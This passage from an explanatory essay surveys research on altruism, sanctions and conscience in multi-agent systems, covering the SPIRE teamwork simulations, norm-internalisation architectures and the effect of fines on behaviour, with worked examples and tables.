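- **Route C**, open only to the selfish cars, always takes 60 minutes.

If the caring cars were selfish too, they would take route B, the others would take route C, and every trip would last 60 minutes. But if the 60 selfish cars are already on route B, a caring car that joined them would take 61 minutes and delay 60 other cars by a minute each, adding 121 minutes to the total travel time. To spare the others, it takes the 120-minute route instead. The selfish cars gain nothing from this, because they could have had a 60-minute trip on route C. The average trip now lasts 90 minutes instead of 60.

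Brown proved that the harm from partial altruism is greatest when half the traffic is altruistic and disappears as that share approaches zero or one. When delays rise linearly with traffic, partial altruism can make congestion up to 1.5 times as bad as complete selfishness would, while complete selfishness is at most 1.33 times as bad as the optimum. The potential harm is larger on roads where delays rise more steeply.

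Partial altruism isn't always harmful. On parallel routes that every vehicle can use, earlier research found that altruists never make congestion worse. Chen and colleagues also found that when each agent chooses one resource from the same list, the bound on the price of anarchy falls steadily as complete altruists replace selfish agents. A designer who wants to introduce altruists gradually therefore needs to know which options the selfish agents have.

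### More concern than learning agents need

Excessive concern can also cause practical problems when agents learn. In *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) trained groups of seven agents in Cleanup and Commons Harvest. The agents first learned to maximise their own rewards, then exchanged a growing proportion of those rewards, which gave each agent a stake in the others' success. The table expresses these proportions as prosocial weights and shows the group's total reward, averaged over five training runs.

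| Prosocial weight | Commons Harvest | Cleanup |
|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | 295 | 3,646 |
| 0.4 | 540 | 4,173 |
| 0.5 | 510 | 4,613 |
| 0.6 | 524 | 4,289 |

Totals were highest at a weight of 0.4 in Commons Harvest and 0.5 in Cleanup. Lower weights did significantly worse. Slightly higher weights also gave lower totals, but the declines were small enough to be due to chance.

The researchers also trained agents that had never encountered others before. In both games, these agents did best at the same weights, outperforming agents that valued everyone's reward equally. Willis and colleagues suggest that a larger personal stake eases the learning problems that come with a fully shared reward. *SocialJax* (2025), a set of test environments for learning agents, cites the same problems as a reason to avoid fully shared rewards.

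In a third game, sharing rewards slightly reduced the total reward. Agents can eat red mushrooms, which reward only the eater, or green ones, which reward everyone. Eating a mushroom makes more of the same colour grow, so even a selfish agent does better in the long run by eating green ones. The agents had already learned this during selfish training, so there was little conflict left for sharing to resolve. A designer who sees poor results should therefore check whether the agents have a conflict of interest or have failed to learn what is good for them.

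### Whose welfare counts

So far, social welfare has included only the agents in the game. This can be a serious omission when their choices affect anyone else.

Suppose two firms sell the same product at a price of 100 minus their total output, and each unit costs 40 to make. If one firm makes 20 units, the other earns the most by making 20 as well. Two selfish firms therefore sell 40 units at a price of 60, and each earns 400. Their customers also benefit, because many would have paid more than 60. The total difference between what customers would have paid and what they do pay, called consumer surplus, is 800.

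Now suppose each firm values the other's profit as much as its own. Both want to maximise their joint profit, so they cut total output to 30 and the price rises to 70. Each firm now earns 450, but consumer surplus falls to 450.

| What each firm values | Total output | Price | Profit per firm | Consumer surplus | Total surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its own profit | 40 | 60 | 400 | 800 | 1,600 |
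| Both firms' profits equally | 30 | 70 | 450 | 450 | 1,350 |
| Its own profit, plus half the other firm's profit and half of consumer surplus | 48 | 52 | 288 | 1,152 | 1,728 |
| Both firms' profits and consumer surplus equally | 60 | 40 | 0 | 1,800 | 1,800 |

The second row is a success by the usual measure of cooperation among the agents, but for everyone else the two firms are a cartel. They don't have to communicate or agree on anything, because each restricts its output out of concern for the other.

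Apt and Schäfer also found an infinite selfishness level for Cournot competition, in which firms choose how much to produce. But their measure of welfare counts only the firms' profits, so the "optimum" that selfishness prevents is the cartel outcome, and customers are better off without it.

The same weight on others' interests can raise or lower output, depending on whose interests count. If each firm gives a weight of 0.5 to the other's profit alone, total output falls from 40 to about 34. If it gives that weight to customers as well, output rises to 48. But the firms then earn less than selfish ones would, so their owners have little reason to build in concern for customers unless someone requires it.

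It can also be sensible for an agent to consider the welfare of fewer others. *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2023) describes a ring in which each agent can give up 1 to provide 3 to the next agent. An agent needs to care only about that neighbour, since its choice affects nobody else. Agents can create this concern by sharing rewards. For everyone to cooperate in a ring of ten, each agent can keep at most 25 percent of its own rewards if it shares the rest equally with all the others, but up to 75 percent if it shares only with the agent that can help it.

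### Settling on an equilibrium

A designer therefore has to specify whose welfare the agents consider and how much weight they give it. If several equilibria remain, the designer also needs a way to select one.

In the public goods game that pays out only if two agents contribute, the order of moves can make it safe to contribute. Suppose the four agents choose one after another in public, each has a prosocial weight of 0.75, and all of them know this. The first agent can then work out that the others will follow if it contributes. When all four choose at the same time, they don't have that assurance.

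Selection is harder when the best outcome requires identical agents to do different things. In an example from Willis and colleagues, three agents do best as a group if exactly two of them cooperate:

| Agents cooperating | Payoff of each cooperator | Payoff of each defector | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 2.5 | 5 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 4 | 7 |
| 3 | 2 | – | 6 |

If each of three agents keeps 60 percent of its reward and gives 20 percent to each of the others, any arrangement in which two cooperate and one defects is an equilibrium. There are three such arrangements, and equal sharing doesn't determine which agent should defect. Increasing their concern for one another doesn't help, because it affects all three agents in the same way.

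Willis and colleagues propose choosing the defector in advance and setting unequal shares so that each agent does best by taking its assigned action, whatever the others do. In their solution, the defector gives away most of its reward and ends with about 1.1, while the two cooperators end with about 3 each. Alternatively, the agents could keep the equal shares and choose the defector by random draw. No agent would then gain by ignoring the result if the other two followed it.

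## What happened when sanctions and conscience were tested in the same agents?

Between 1999 and 2003, researchers at Harvard and Bar-Ilan University gave the same simulated agents both an external sanction and an internal conscience. Their program, SPIRE (SharedPlans Intention Reconciliation Experiments), models a team that looks after a network of workstations. For example, someone might offer an agent a ticket to a lecture at the same hour it has promised to upgrade an operating system. The agent can keep its promise or default, which means dropping the task for the outside offer.

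### The temptation to default

*Intention Reconciliation in the Context of Teamwork* (Sullivan, Glass and colleagues, 1999) simulates a team of 12 agents. Each week, a central scheduler assigns 400 one-hour tasks worth between 5 and 100, and an agent earns the value of each task it does. The agents then receive about 300 outside offers worth between 100 and 195, each of which clashes with an assigned task.

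When an agent defaults, the team loses about 109, which represents the effort of finding a replacement. If no teammate is free, the task goes undone and the loss grows by four times the task's value. All 12 agents share the loss equally.

Suppose an agent with a task worth 60 receives an offer of 180, and a teammate is free to take over the task. If the agent defaults, it pays 9 of the 109 and gains 111. The team's total income rises by 71, because the replacement still earns the 60. If no teammate is free, the team's total falls by 229, but the defaulter still gains 91.

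Defaulting can therefore be good for the group, unlike free riding in the public goods game. When a replacement is available, a default raises the team's total for 18 of the 20 possible offer values. Without a replacement, a default can raise the total only if the task is worth 15 or less.

The external sanction works through each agent's record. Every agent starts with a score of 0, which the program updates each week:

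new score = 0.5 × old score − defaults with a replacement − 5 × defaults without one

The scheduler ranks the agents by score and gives the most valuable tasks to those at the top. In most runs, it assigned ten tasks per agent this way and the rest at random.

When Sullivan and colleagues removed the sanction by assigning every task at random, agents defaulted on more than 90 percent of offers and their average income was negative. Each agent had considered its share of the cost of its own defaults, but it also had to pay for everyone else's. When the researchers assigned ten or more tasks per agent by rank, agents earned slightly more than they would have if nobody had defaulted.

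### A private record of reliability

Glass and Grosz (2003), in *Socially Conscious Decision-Making*, added the conscience as "brownie points", a count each agent keeps of its own reliability. No other agent sees the count, and it doesn't affect which tasks the agent receives.

If the agent keeps its task: new points = old points + offer value ÷ task value

If the agent defaults: new points = old points − (task value)² ÷ offer value

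An agent gains the most points when it turns down a lucrative offer so it can do a minor task, and loses the most when it drops a valuable task for a modest offer. Unlike Hogg and Jennings's social weights, this method doesn't require the agent to estimate what its teammates value.

To make a decision, the agent works out its expected income and its brownie points under each option. Income and points have different units, so it divides each figure by the larger of the two options' figures. It then combines the results using a conscience weight w between 0 and 1, and picks the option with the higher utility:

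utility = (1 − w) × scaled income + w × scaled brownie points

The table shows the result of this rule for the agent with a task worth 60 and an offer of 180, when a replacement is available. In this example, the agent has 500 points and expects its rank to bring it tasks worth 900 next week if it keeps its promise, or 880 if it defaults. The agent multiplies next week's income by 4 to represent all future weeks, with each week counting 80 percent as much as the one before.

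| | Keep the task | Take the offer |
|---|---|---|
| Income now | 60 | 180 − 9 = 171 |
| Expected future income | 4 × 900 = 3,600 | 4 × 880 = 3,520 |
| Total expected income | 3,660 | 3,691 |
| Scaled income | 0.992 | 1 |
| Brownie points | 500 + 3 = 503 | 500 − 20 = 480 |
| Scaled brownie points | 1 | 0.954 |
| Utility if w = 0.1 | 0.992 | 0.995 |
| Utility if w = 0.3 | 0.994 | 0.986 |

An agent with a conscience weight of 0.1 takes the offer, and one with a weight of 0.3 keeps the task. The decision changes at a weight of about 0.16.

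Whether an agent defaults also depends on its record. With 2,000 points instead of 500, an agent with a weight of 0.3 would default, because losing 20 points would take away a much smaller share of its record. A long history of reliability therefore makes the next default easier. Each default also shrinks the record, which makes the next loss proportionally larger and another default harder.

### Why a moderate conscience earned the most

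Glass and Grosz ran teams of 12 agents for 52 simulated weeks, left out the first ten weeks and averaged 30 runs for each setting. As they raised the conscience weight, agents defaulted less and earned more from the team's own tasks. Total income, which includes outside offers, peaked at a weight of about 0.3, although nearby weights produced about the same income. They had expected the peak to be near 1.

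Their explanation is that agents with a very strong conscience turn down offers that would more than make up for the group's loss. This happens in the worked example, where the agent with a weight of 0.3 keeps its task and the team misses out on 71.

The formulas also don't account for whether a replacement is available. An agent loses the same 20 points whether its default gains the team 71 or loses it 229. The external sanction does depend on availability, taking 5 from the agent's score when nobody can take over and 1 otherwise.

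A conscience of this kind should therefore be least useful when teammates are usually free. Glass and Grosz's results fit this prediction. When they cut the team's workload from ten tasks per hour to six or two, total income was highest with no conscience. They argue that designers would still want some conscience, because agents without one default the most and earn the least from the team's tasks. That is a good reason if a designer needs the team's work done, but not if the designer only wants to maximize the agents' income.

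The results also changed sharply between weights of 0 and 0.1, which Glass and Grosz could not explain. The scaling may be responsible. Expected future income makes up most of the total under both options, so in the worked example a gain of 31 becomes a difference of less than 1 percent, while the difference in brownie points is almost 5 percent. Even a weight of 0.1 on brownie points can therefore have a large effect.

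*Promises and Endogenous Reneging Costs* also finds that a moderate conscience works best, but for a different reason. In its model, two partners each promise a level of effort and then choose how hard to work. If both strongly dislike breaking promises, each can safely promise slightly less than the other, so neither is willing to promise much. If their dislike is moderate, a partner can respond to a low promise by reducing its own effort, so promising little gives no advantage.

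### What happened when agents knew the end date

In most of their experiments, Glass and Grosz had agents behave as if the collaboration would never end. They also tested agents that knew it would end after week 52. The two groups defaulted equally often at first but clearly diverged from about week 41. In the final week, those that knew the end date defaulted nearly three times as often.

The sanction works only by reducing future income, so it weakens as the end approaches. To value their future income, the agents multiply next week's expected income by 4 when the future is open-ended, by about 3.6 when ten weeks remain and by 0.8 when one week remains. In the final week they have no future income to lose.

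These agents had a conscience weight of 0.5, and the brownie-point formulas didn't change. But in the final week, the agent in the worked example would compare an income of 60 with one of 171. Its scaled income from keeping the task would fall from 0.99 to 0.35, and it would need a conscience weight above 0.93 to turn down the offer. The conscience had been strong enough earlier only because the sanction offset most of the gain from defaulting and the rest was small compared with the large future income.

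An agent with a prosocial weight doesn't have this problem, because it values others' payoffs on the same scale as its own. Glass and Grosz recommend that agents never know exactly when a collaboration will end, but a designer could also change how the agents compare income with conscience.

### Why conscience helped under only one policy

Grosz, Kraus and colleagues (2002), in *The Influence of Social Norms and Social Consciousness on Intention Reconciliation*, compared two external policies in teams of 60 agents, each of which received about ten outside offers a week. The first was the ranking policy, which gives reliable agents better tasks. The second assigns all tasks at random but reduces an agent's pay for ten of them each week, mainly according to its own record:

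share of pay kept = 1.04 / (1 + e^((x − 5) / 1.5))

Here x measures how bad the agent's record is. It halves each week, then rises by 1 for each new default with a replacement and by 1.1 for each without one.

| Defaults per week, all with a replacement | Long-run value of x | Share of pay kept |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 92% |
| 2.5 | 5 | 52% |
| 5 | 10 | 4% |

A second discount, usually of no more than 20 percent, depends on the whole group's record.

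The researchers looked for the combination of conscience weight and concern for future income that gave agents the highest average income. The best conscience weight was 0.1 under the ranking policy and 0 under the discount policy.

Grosz and colleagues suspect this is because agents can predict the penalty for defaulting more accurately under the discount policy. Under the ranking policy, the penalty depends on how many teammates also default. An agent knows only its own position in the current and previous weeks, so it has to guess. To save computation, it also ignores any defaults it has already made that week, so its fifth default can seem to carry no larger penalty than its first. However, each default lowers its brownie points, which provides some of the restraint that the estimate doesn't.

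Under the discount policy, an agent knows how its own record affects its pay and recalculates after every default, so it can see the cost rising without a conscience. Adding a conscience makes it refuse offers that were worth taking.

This explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate it. The discount policy is also harsher, because the pay it takes away disappears from the simulation, while the ranking policy only moves good tasks from one agent to another. Agents under the discount policy may not have needed a conscience because the penalty already deterred them enough. Separating the two explanations would require giving agents under the ranking policy better predictions without changing the penalty.

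The discount policy led to fewer defaults than the ranking policy and more income from the team's own tasks, but agents' total income tended to be lower. It also worked better when outside offers were frequent. With three outside offers for every four tasks, 48 percent of the offers under the ranking policy came when no replacement was available, compared with 6 percent under the discount policy. Agents under the ranking policy had defaulted so often that they used up the supply of free teammates.

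*Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) proposes a similar use of reputation for current AI agents. Agents with a poor reputation would face mandatory oversight and caps on the value of their transactions, while trusted agents would work with little intervention. If the limits depend on an agent's own record rather than its rank among competitors, the agent can predict what it will lose by defaulting.

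### Teammates without a conscience

Grosz and colleagues also mixed agents with a conscience weight of 0.1 and agents with none, under the ranking policy. In every mixed team, the agents without a conscience earned slightly more. But a team of only these agents earned less per agent than a team in which everyone had a conscience. Both kinds of agent earned more as the share with a conscience grew.

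Defaulting again creates a free-rider problem because a defaulter keeps the whole outside offer but bears only a sixtieth of the group's loss. Agents with a conscience default less often, which reduces the losses everyone shares.

An earlier experiment, in Sullivan, Grosz and Kraus's *Intention Reconciliation by Collaborative Agents* (2000), had suggested that agents with a conscience might do better when outside offers were rare. When there was one offer for every ten tasks and eleven twelfths of the team had a conscience, the agents with a conscience earned 0.950 on a standardised scale and those without earned 0.935. But the researchers had chosen the agents' settings for a much higher rate of offers. When Grosz and colleagues found the best settings for a moderate rate and repeated the comparison, the agents without a conscience did better.

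The experiments from 2000 also showed how a sanction can weaken a conscience. Some agents gave less weight to future income than others did, so they defaulted more, fell to the bottom of the ranking and received less valuable tasks. The brownie-point penalty depends on the square of the task's value. An agent loses 40 points for dropping a task worth 80 to take an offer of 160, but only 10 for dropping a task worth 40 to take the same offer. The sanction therefore left these agents with tasks that carried small brownie-point penalties, and they defaulted even more.

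Grosz and colleagues conclude that designers have little incentive to build less responsible agents, because the individual gain is so small. This is reasonable if designers ignore small differences or care about the whole team's results. But if users keep switching to whichever agent earns more, as in Tewolde and colleagues' simulated population, less responsible agents can spread even with a small advantage.

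### Replacing the conscience with a fee

Das, Grosz and Pfeffer (2002), in *Learning and Decision-Making for Intention Reconciliation*, built a simpler version of SPIRE that shows how sanctions and conscience can substitute for each other. Each agent defaults when an outside offer beats its assigned task by more than the agent's cutoff. The researchers proved that an agent follows this kind of rule if it weighs how defaulting will affect its future pay. An agent that is simply reluctant to default can follow the same rule.

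As in the earlier experiments, agents earned the most on average with an intermediate cutoff. From this, Das and colleagues estimated that each default cost the group about 2, in a model where a typical task was worth about 1. They proposed charging agents 2 for each default instead of tracking individual reputations. Agents would then behave roughly as if they had a cutoff of 2, and none could gain by being less responsible than the rest. However, a fixed fee could become wrong if the environment changed.

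Sanctions and conscience can have different effects when agents also choose whether to make a commitment. Teague and Sonenberg, in *Investigating Commitment Flexibility in Multi-Agent Contracts*, studied agents that receive one round of offers, then a second that may tempt them to break their first agreement. According to Grosz and colleagues' account of the results, penalties and a version of brownie points both reduced defaults, but penalties generally led to worse results for the group. Agents that expected a better offer later stayed out of joint tasks in the first round to avoid a penalty for leaving.

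### When agents choose their own level of restraint

In the main SPIRE experiments, the researchers set the conscience weights, which the agents could not change, and kept the ones that worked best. Das and colleagues tested what happens when agents learn how much they gain from restraint. Each learner compared its earnings over the five steps after a default with its earnings over the five steps after keeping a task, and adjusted its cutoff to match the difference.

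A single learner did almost as well as the best fixed cutoff tested. Among nine agents with a cutoff of 2, for example, it earned 2.25 per step, compared with 2.26 for the best fixed cutoff. When all ten agents learned, they defaulted on 87 to 98 percent of the occasions when an outside offer was worth more than the task. They earned 1.98 each, about the same as the best an agent could do among nine others that always took the better offer. Two learners on their own defaulted on about 69 percent of such occasions and earned 2.14 each.

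Das and colleagues attribute the poor result with ten learners to noisy estimates, but free riding probably explains much of it too. In their model, a default eventually lowers the group members' total earnings by about 2 by damaging the group's reputation, and lowers the defaulter's earnings by another 0.5 by damaging its own. The defaulter bears only about 0.7 of this 2.5 loss in a group of ten, compared with 1.5 in a pair. Even an agent that learns accurately from its own earnings will therefore default too often, and more so in a larger group.

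A learner with an adjustable conscience would face the same pressure to reduce it. The proposed fee would raise the private cost of a default to about 2.2 in a group of ten, close to the full cost to the group. Das and colleagues didn't test the fee with learning agents, however. SPIRE records every default without error, so these experiments don't show how well the sanctions would work with imperfect monitoring.

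## Can an outside rule become an agent's own motive, or weaken it?

In SPIRE, an agent's conscience followed the same formula however often the agent had been penalised, but people's motives can change. Internalisation happens when an agent comes to follow a norm without needing the sanction. For example, a child who shares toys to avoid a scolding may later share them without that threat. A sanction or payment can also weaken a motive the agent already had, which is called crowding out. An adult who helps a neighbour for free may lose interest after receiving a small payment for it.

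### From obeying a rule to endorsing it

The psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan describe several steps between obeying a rule out of fear and fully endorsing it. The table applies their self-determination theory to a person playing the public goods game.

| Step | Why the person contributes | What would probably end it |
|---|---|---|
| External regulation | To avoid a fine or earn a reward | The end of enforcement |
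| Introjection | To feel pride or avoid shame | A group that attaches no shame to withholding |
| Identification | They accept what the rule is for | Evidence that contributions no longer help |
| Integration | The rule has become part of who they are | A change in their values |
| Intrinsic motivation | They enjoy contributing | Boredom |

Everyone in the table contributes while the fine is in force, so we can't tell from their behaviour which step they have reached. According to the theory, sanctions and rewards can also undermine intrinsic motivation.

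### Ranking obligations and desires

An artificial agent needs to represent the difference between what it wants and what a rule requires. *The BOID Architecture* (Broersen, Dastani and colleagues, 2001) puts desires and obligations in separate components. BOID stands for beliefs, obligations, intentions and desires, where intentions are decisions the agent has already made. Each component holds "if–then" rules, and a fixed order of priority settles conflicts between them.

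Suppose an agent has an obligation to contribute its tokens when a round opens and a desire to keep them. It starts with what it observes and applies its belief rules until they yield nothing new. Then it applies one rule from the next component in its order and uses its belief rules again to work out what follows. If obligations come next, the agent adds "contribute" to its conclusions, which blocks the desire to keep the tokens. If desires come next, it adds "keep", which blocks the obligation.

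Beliefs have to come first, or the agent would engage in wishful thinking. Obligations, intentions and desires can then be ranked in six ways. The agent is social in the three orders where obligations outrank desires, and selfish in the other three. Even a social agent can break a rule if its intentions outrank both its obligations and its desires and it had already decided to spend the tokens elsewhere.

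Breaking one rule can activate another. In an example Broersen and colleagues discuss, Al has promised incompatible tasks to Bob and Chris, and another norm requires him to tell Bob if he won't do Bob's task. Skipping the task may do little harm, but failing to tell Bob would make Al seem unreliable. A fuller version of BOID therefore works out all the consequences of each choice before selecting one.

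A social BOID agent contributes without any fine, but only because its designer ranked its obligations above its desires. Sanctions can't move a rule from the agent's obligations to its desires, which is roughly what integration would require. BOID can represent an agent before and after internalisation, but it has no process for getting the agent from the first state to the second.

### How a norm gains and loses force

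EMIL-I-A, an architecture that Daniel Villatoro Segura developed with Giulia Andrighetto, Rosaria Conte and others, does include such a process. Villatoro Segura (2011) explains in *Social Norms for Self-Policing Multi-agent Systems and Virtual Societies* that an agent must first recognise that a norm exists. In one version, it must hear at least two statements of the norm, such as "you should not take advantage of your group members by shirking", and observe ten actions that comply with or defend it. Statements count only if they come from agents that have cooperated.

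The agent then believes that the norm exists, that it applies to the agent, and that others enforce it. How strongly these beliefs affect its choices depends on the norm's salience, a number from 0 to 1 that represents how active the norm seems to be in the group. The agent updates it after every interaction:

new salience = old salience + (sum of weighted cues) ÷ (number of neighbours × a scaling constant)

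| Cue | Weight |
|---|---|
| The agent complies | +0.99 |
| The agent breaks the norm | −0.99 |
| Another agent complies | +0.33 |
| A violation goes unpunished | −0.66 |
| The agent gives, receives or sees a bare punishment | +0.33 |
| The agent gives, receives or sees a punishment that states the norm | +0.99 |
| Someone states the norm | +0.99 |

Suppose three agents in the four-agent game contribute and one free rides. For each contributor, the cues add up to 0.99 if nobody punishes the free rider. A punishment alone raises the sum to 1.98, and one that states the norm raises it to 2.64. Without enforcement, the norm's salience for a contributor holds steady if two of the other three agents free ride, because the cues cancel out, but falls if all three do.

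The agent's probability of cooperating depends on salience and self-interest. Self-interest makes the agent more likely to repeat an action that has just raised its payoff. At this stage the agent still adopts the norm because it expects enforcement, and it would drop the norm if that expectation changed.

A further module makes complying with a norm one of the agent's own goals. The agent then stops weighing penalties against gains, which saves computation. Villatoro Segura reports that agents with this module performed efficiently and could still adapt. Adapting matters because an agent that never reconsidered a norm would keep following it after it had become harmful.

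### Punishment with and without a reason

The large weight on stating the norm reflects the hypothesis that punishment works on people partly by informing them that a norm exists. Villatoro Segura had 80 students play a public goods game, each grouped with three players that the student didn't know were programmed. After ten rounds, between zero and three of these players began to punish free riding. A punished student lost the same amount of money however many players punished them, yet students cooperated most when all three did. The chance of being punished also rose, from 90 percent with one punisher to 99.9 percent with three, but Villatoro Segura considers this increase too small to explain the result.

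EMIL-I-A agents that took the students' place also cooperated more when the other players punished. But the extra effect of being punished by all three players was weaker in the agents than in the students, so the architecture only partly reproduces the result that motivated it.

In *The Normative Power of Sanction*, Andrighetto and Villatoro compared the two kinds of punishment among 100 simulated agents that met in random pairs to play a prisoner's dilemma. Two cooperators earned 3 each, and an agent that defected against a cooperator earned 5. Cooperators could then punish defectors. Some agents knew the norm from the start, and in one condition, agents that had recognised the norm also stated it when they punished.

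With a penalty of 5 for defectors, punishment produced cooperation whether or not the punishers stated the norm. With a penalty of 3, punishment alone failed, and punishment that stated the norm worked only if at least 70 agents knew the norm at the start. A penalty of 3 was too small to deter defection by itself because agents initially punished about half the time, so the penalty had to exceed 4 to outweigh the gain of 2 from defecting. When agents stated the norm, its salience made up for the low penalty.

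With the larger penalty, agents that stated the norm punished less often than agents that only punished (31,221 times versus 37,757), and their total cost was about 17 percent lower (51,515 versus 62,300). In a separate run, punishment became impossible after step 600. Cooperation then lasted longer among agents that had stated the norm, but defection eventually returned.

These results follow largely from the weights Andrighetto and Villatoro chose. They assumed that stating the norm raises its salience three times as much as punishment alone does, so the simulation shows what would happen if that were true.

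Villatoro Segura's second experiment with people tests the assumption more directly. Each player in a group of four had 20 tokens per round and a return of 0.4 for every token contributed. The groups played ten rounds without punishment, ten in which a player could spend a token to take 3 from someone else, and ten more without punishment. Each of the two conditions had 48 participants. In one, punishers could attach a free message naming the correct contribution and giving a reason for it.

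Groups whose punishers could send messages contributed more, and more steadily, while punishing less. Punishers sent no message about half the time, and 43 percent of the time they chose "because that way we all are better off". They rarely chose the reason closest to a pure norm, that contributing "is what is supposed to be done". Naming an amount may also have helped simply by giving the group a common target. The experiment therefore supports explaining a punishment, but it doesn't show that the explanation works by appealing to duty.

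Villatoro Segura then ran a matching simulation in which EMIL-I-A agents treated every message as a statement of the norm. Cooperation reached 70 to 80 percent with messages and about 50 percent without. After punishment ended, cooperation declined in both groups, but more slowly in the group with messages.

### Softer signals

Agents can also express disapproval without punishing anyone. Tzeng, Ajmeri and Singh (2024), in *Norm Enforcement with a Soft Touch*, simulated a pandemic among 100 learning agents, 30 of them infected at the start. A norm prohibited visibly ill agents from entering public places, on penalty of forced quarantine. Agents could also send explicit warnings, express emotions, or give hints, such as behaving coldly towards an ill agent. An agent could learn from signals aimed at itself or at others in the same place.

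The researchers kept the total amount of communication equal. In the group with penalties alone, the probability of a penalty was 38 percent. In the groups with softer signals, it was 20 percent for a penalty and 18 percent for a signal. These are averages over 20 runs:

| Communication | Infected agents at home | Vaccinated | Healthy | Died |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 82% | 46% | 41% |
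| Penalties | 96% | 37% | 78% | 20% |
| Penalties and warnings | 95% | 35% | 76% | 21% |
| Penalties and emotions | 95% | 33% | 67% | 29% |
| Penalties and hints | 99% | 94% | 98% | 2% |

Warnings replaced almost half the penalties with little effect on how many infected agents stayed home. Hints produced by far the best health, but probably not by improving compliance with the norm, since isolation rose by only a few percentage points. Vaccination, which the norm didn't mention, changed more.

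The comparison also gives hints an advantage over warnings, because a hint both affected an agent's reward immediately and forecast a penalty, while a warning only forecast one. The agents that received hints could also experience guilt and pleasure. Tzeng and colleagues didn't withdraw the penalties after training, so their results show faster learning under enforcement but not whether the agents had internalised the norm.

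### A fine that made parents later

*A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) studied ten private day-care centres in Haifa, where parents sometimes arrived after closing time and a teacher had to wait with their children. After four weeks of observation, six randomly chosen centres introduced a fine of 10 shekels (then about $2.70) per child for arriving at least ten minutes late. They dropped it twelve weeks later. The table shows the average number of late arrivals per centre per week.

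| | Before the fine | During the fine | After the fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres with a fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centres without | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

When daycare centers began fining parents for picking up their children late, late pickups doubled, and they stayed high after the fine ended. Gneezy and Rustichini's main explanation is that the fine changed what parents expected to happen if they were late. The contract didn't specify what would happen to parents who were often late, so they may have feared something serious, such as losing their child's place. The fine led them to expect nothing worse than a small charge, and cancelling it didn't restore their uncertainty. A larger fine might well have deterred them.

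Another explanation is that the fine turned a favour into a service that parents could buy. Kornhauser, Lu and Tontrup (2019) tested this in *Testing a Fine is a Price in the Lab* by paying participants in advance for a task. Anyone who broke the agreement kept the money but left a partner with extra work. Average performance was the same whether participants who broke the agreement had to pay their partner nothing, a small amount, or an amount proportional to the extra work. Having to pay made prosocial participants less likely to do the task and selfish participants more likely, and these effects cancelled out in the average.

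When the payment went to the experimenter instead of the partner, prosocial participants complied more. This suggests that compensating the partner had made breaking the agreement seem acceptable. Returning fines to the group avoids wasting money, but it may also weaken people's reluctance to cause harm if they see the money as compensation for that harm.

The day-care result isn't a general law. In online surveys about the same situation, respondents said a fine would make them late less often, and that they would return to their earlier behaviour after it ended. Answers about a hypothetical fine are weaker evidence than parents' actual behaviour, but a single field study of ten centres is limited evidence too.

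Villatoro and Andrighetto contrast the fine with the small tax that Ireland introduced on plastic bags in 2002 after a large publicity campaign. Bag use fell by 94 percent within two weeks, and carrying a plastic bag became socially unacceptable. The case fits the view that a charge works better when people understand it as a sign of disapproval, although it isn't clear how much of the effect came from the campaign and how much from the tax.

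### What people infer from a law

Bénabou and Tirole (2025), in *Laws and Norms*, explain mathematically how an incentive can strengthen or weaken other motives. People in their model differ in how much they care about the public good, and they want others to think that they care. In a simple version:

gain from contributing = own concern − cost + incentive + weight on reputation × (average concern of contributors − average concern of non-contributors)

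The last term combines the honour of contributing with the stigma of not contributing. Suppose six people's levels of concern are 0, 4, 4, 6, 6 and 10, and those who care most contribute first. The table shows how the difference between the two averages changes.

| Contributors | Average concern of contributors | Average concern of the rest | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 4 | 6 |
| 3 | 7.3 | 2.7 | 4.7 |
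| 5 | 6 | 0 | 6 |

If an incentive raises the number of contributors from one to three, contributing becomes less of a distinction, and the weaker reputational motive offsets part of the incentive. If it raises the number from three to five, abstaining becomes more shameful, which adds to the incentive. With most realistic distributions of concern, social pressure is weakest when contributing and abstaining are both common, so Bénabou and Tirole recommend the largest incentives in that case.

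People can also infer from a law what the lawmaker knows. If a government knows how many people evade tax, a harsh new penalty may suggest that evasion is common, which makes it seem less shameful. A government that wants to convey that most people pay should therefore choose a milder penalty than it otherwise would. If the government knows how much damage a pollutant does, a heavy penalty suggests that the damage is serious, and people who care about others will pollute less. This reasoning applies only when incentives are costly to use, because otherwise the government could set them high enough to get the behaviour it wanted.

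Bénabou and Tirole cite an experiment by Galbiati, Schlag and van der Weele in which pairs did best if both worked hard. Sanctions for shirking increased effort when the experimenters imposed them. But when a third party imposed them after watching an earlier round, participants who had worked hard concluded that their partners probably hadn't, and reduced their own effort. The same inference could lower contributions in the public goods game, since most people give more when they expect others to.

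### Bonuses that set peers against each other

An incentive can also change what agents want from one another. *Collective Action, Rival Incentives, and the Emergence of Antisocial Norms* (2006) models groups whose members receive incentives to contribute and also influence one another. The outcome depends on the value of the incentive, how strongly members compete for it, and how effective peer pressure is. Peer pressure reinforces the incentive under many conditions, but when members compete for the reward, they can develop a norm against contributing.

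The four-agent game shows how this can happen. Suppose an authority pays 7 tokens to every agent that contributes all 10 of its own. An agent that contributes alone earns 4 + 7 = 11, and if a second agent joins it, each earns 8 + 7 = 15, so the first contributor has a reason to encourage others to contribute.

Suppose the authority instead offers one prize of 12 tokens, which the largest contributors share. A lone contributor earns 4 + 12 = 16, but if a second agent also contributes, each earns 8 + 6 = 14. The contributor is better off if the others keep their tokens, and a group with strong peer pressure could use that pressure to encourage free riding. SPIRE's ranking policy created a similar rivalry, because an agent could move up only if a teammate moved down.

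### Can crowding out happen in an artificial agent?

If an agent has a fixed objective, a sanction can't weaken its concern for others unless the designer builds that effect in. For example, an agent with a prosocial weight of 0.75 gains 0.3 in its objective for each token it contributes. A fine of 0.2 per withheld token raises the advantage of contributing over withholding to 0.5, and removing the fine returns it to 0.3. In EMIL-I-A, punishing a violation always raises the norm's salience, so enforcement can strengthen but not weaken an agent's motive to follow the norm.

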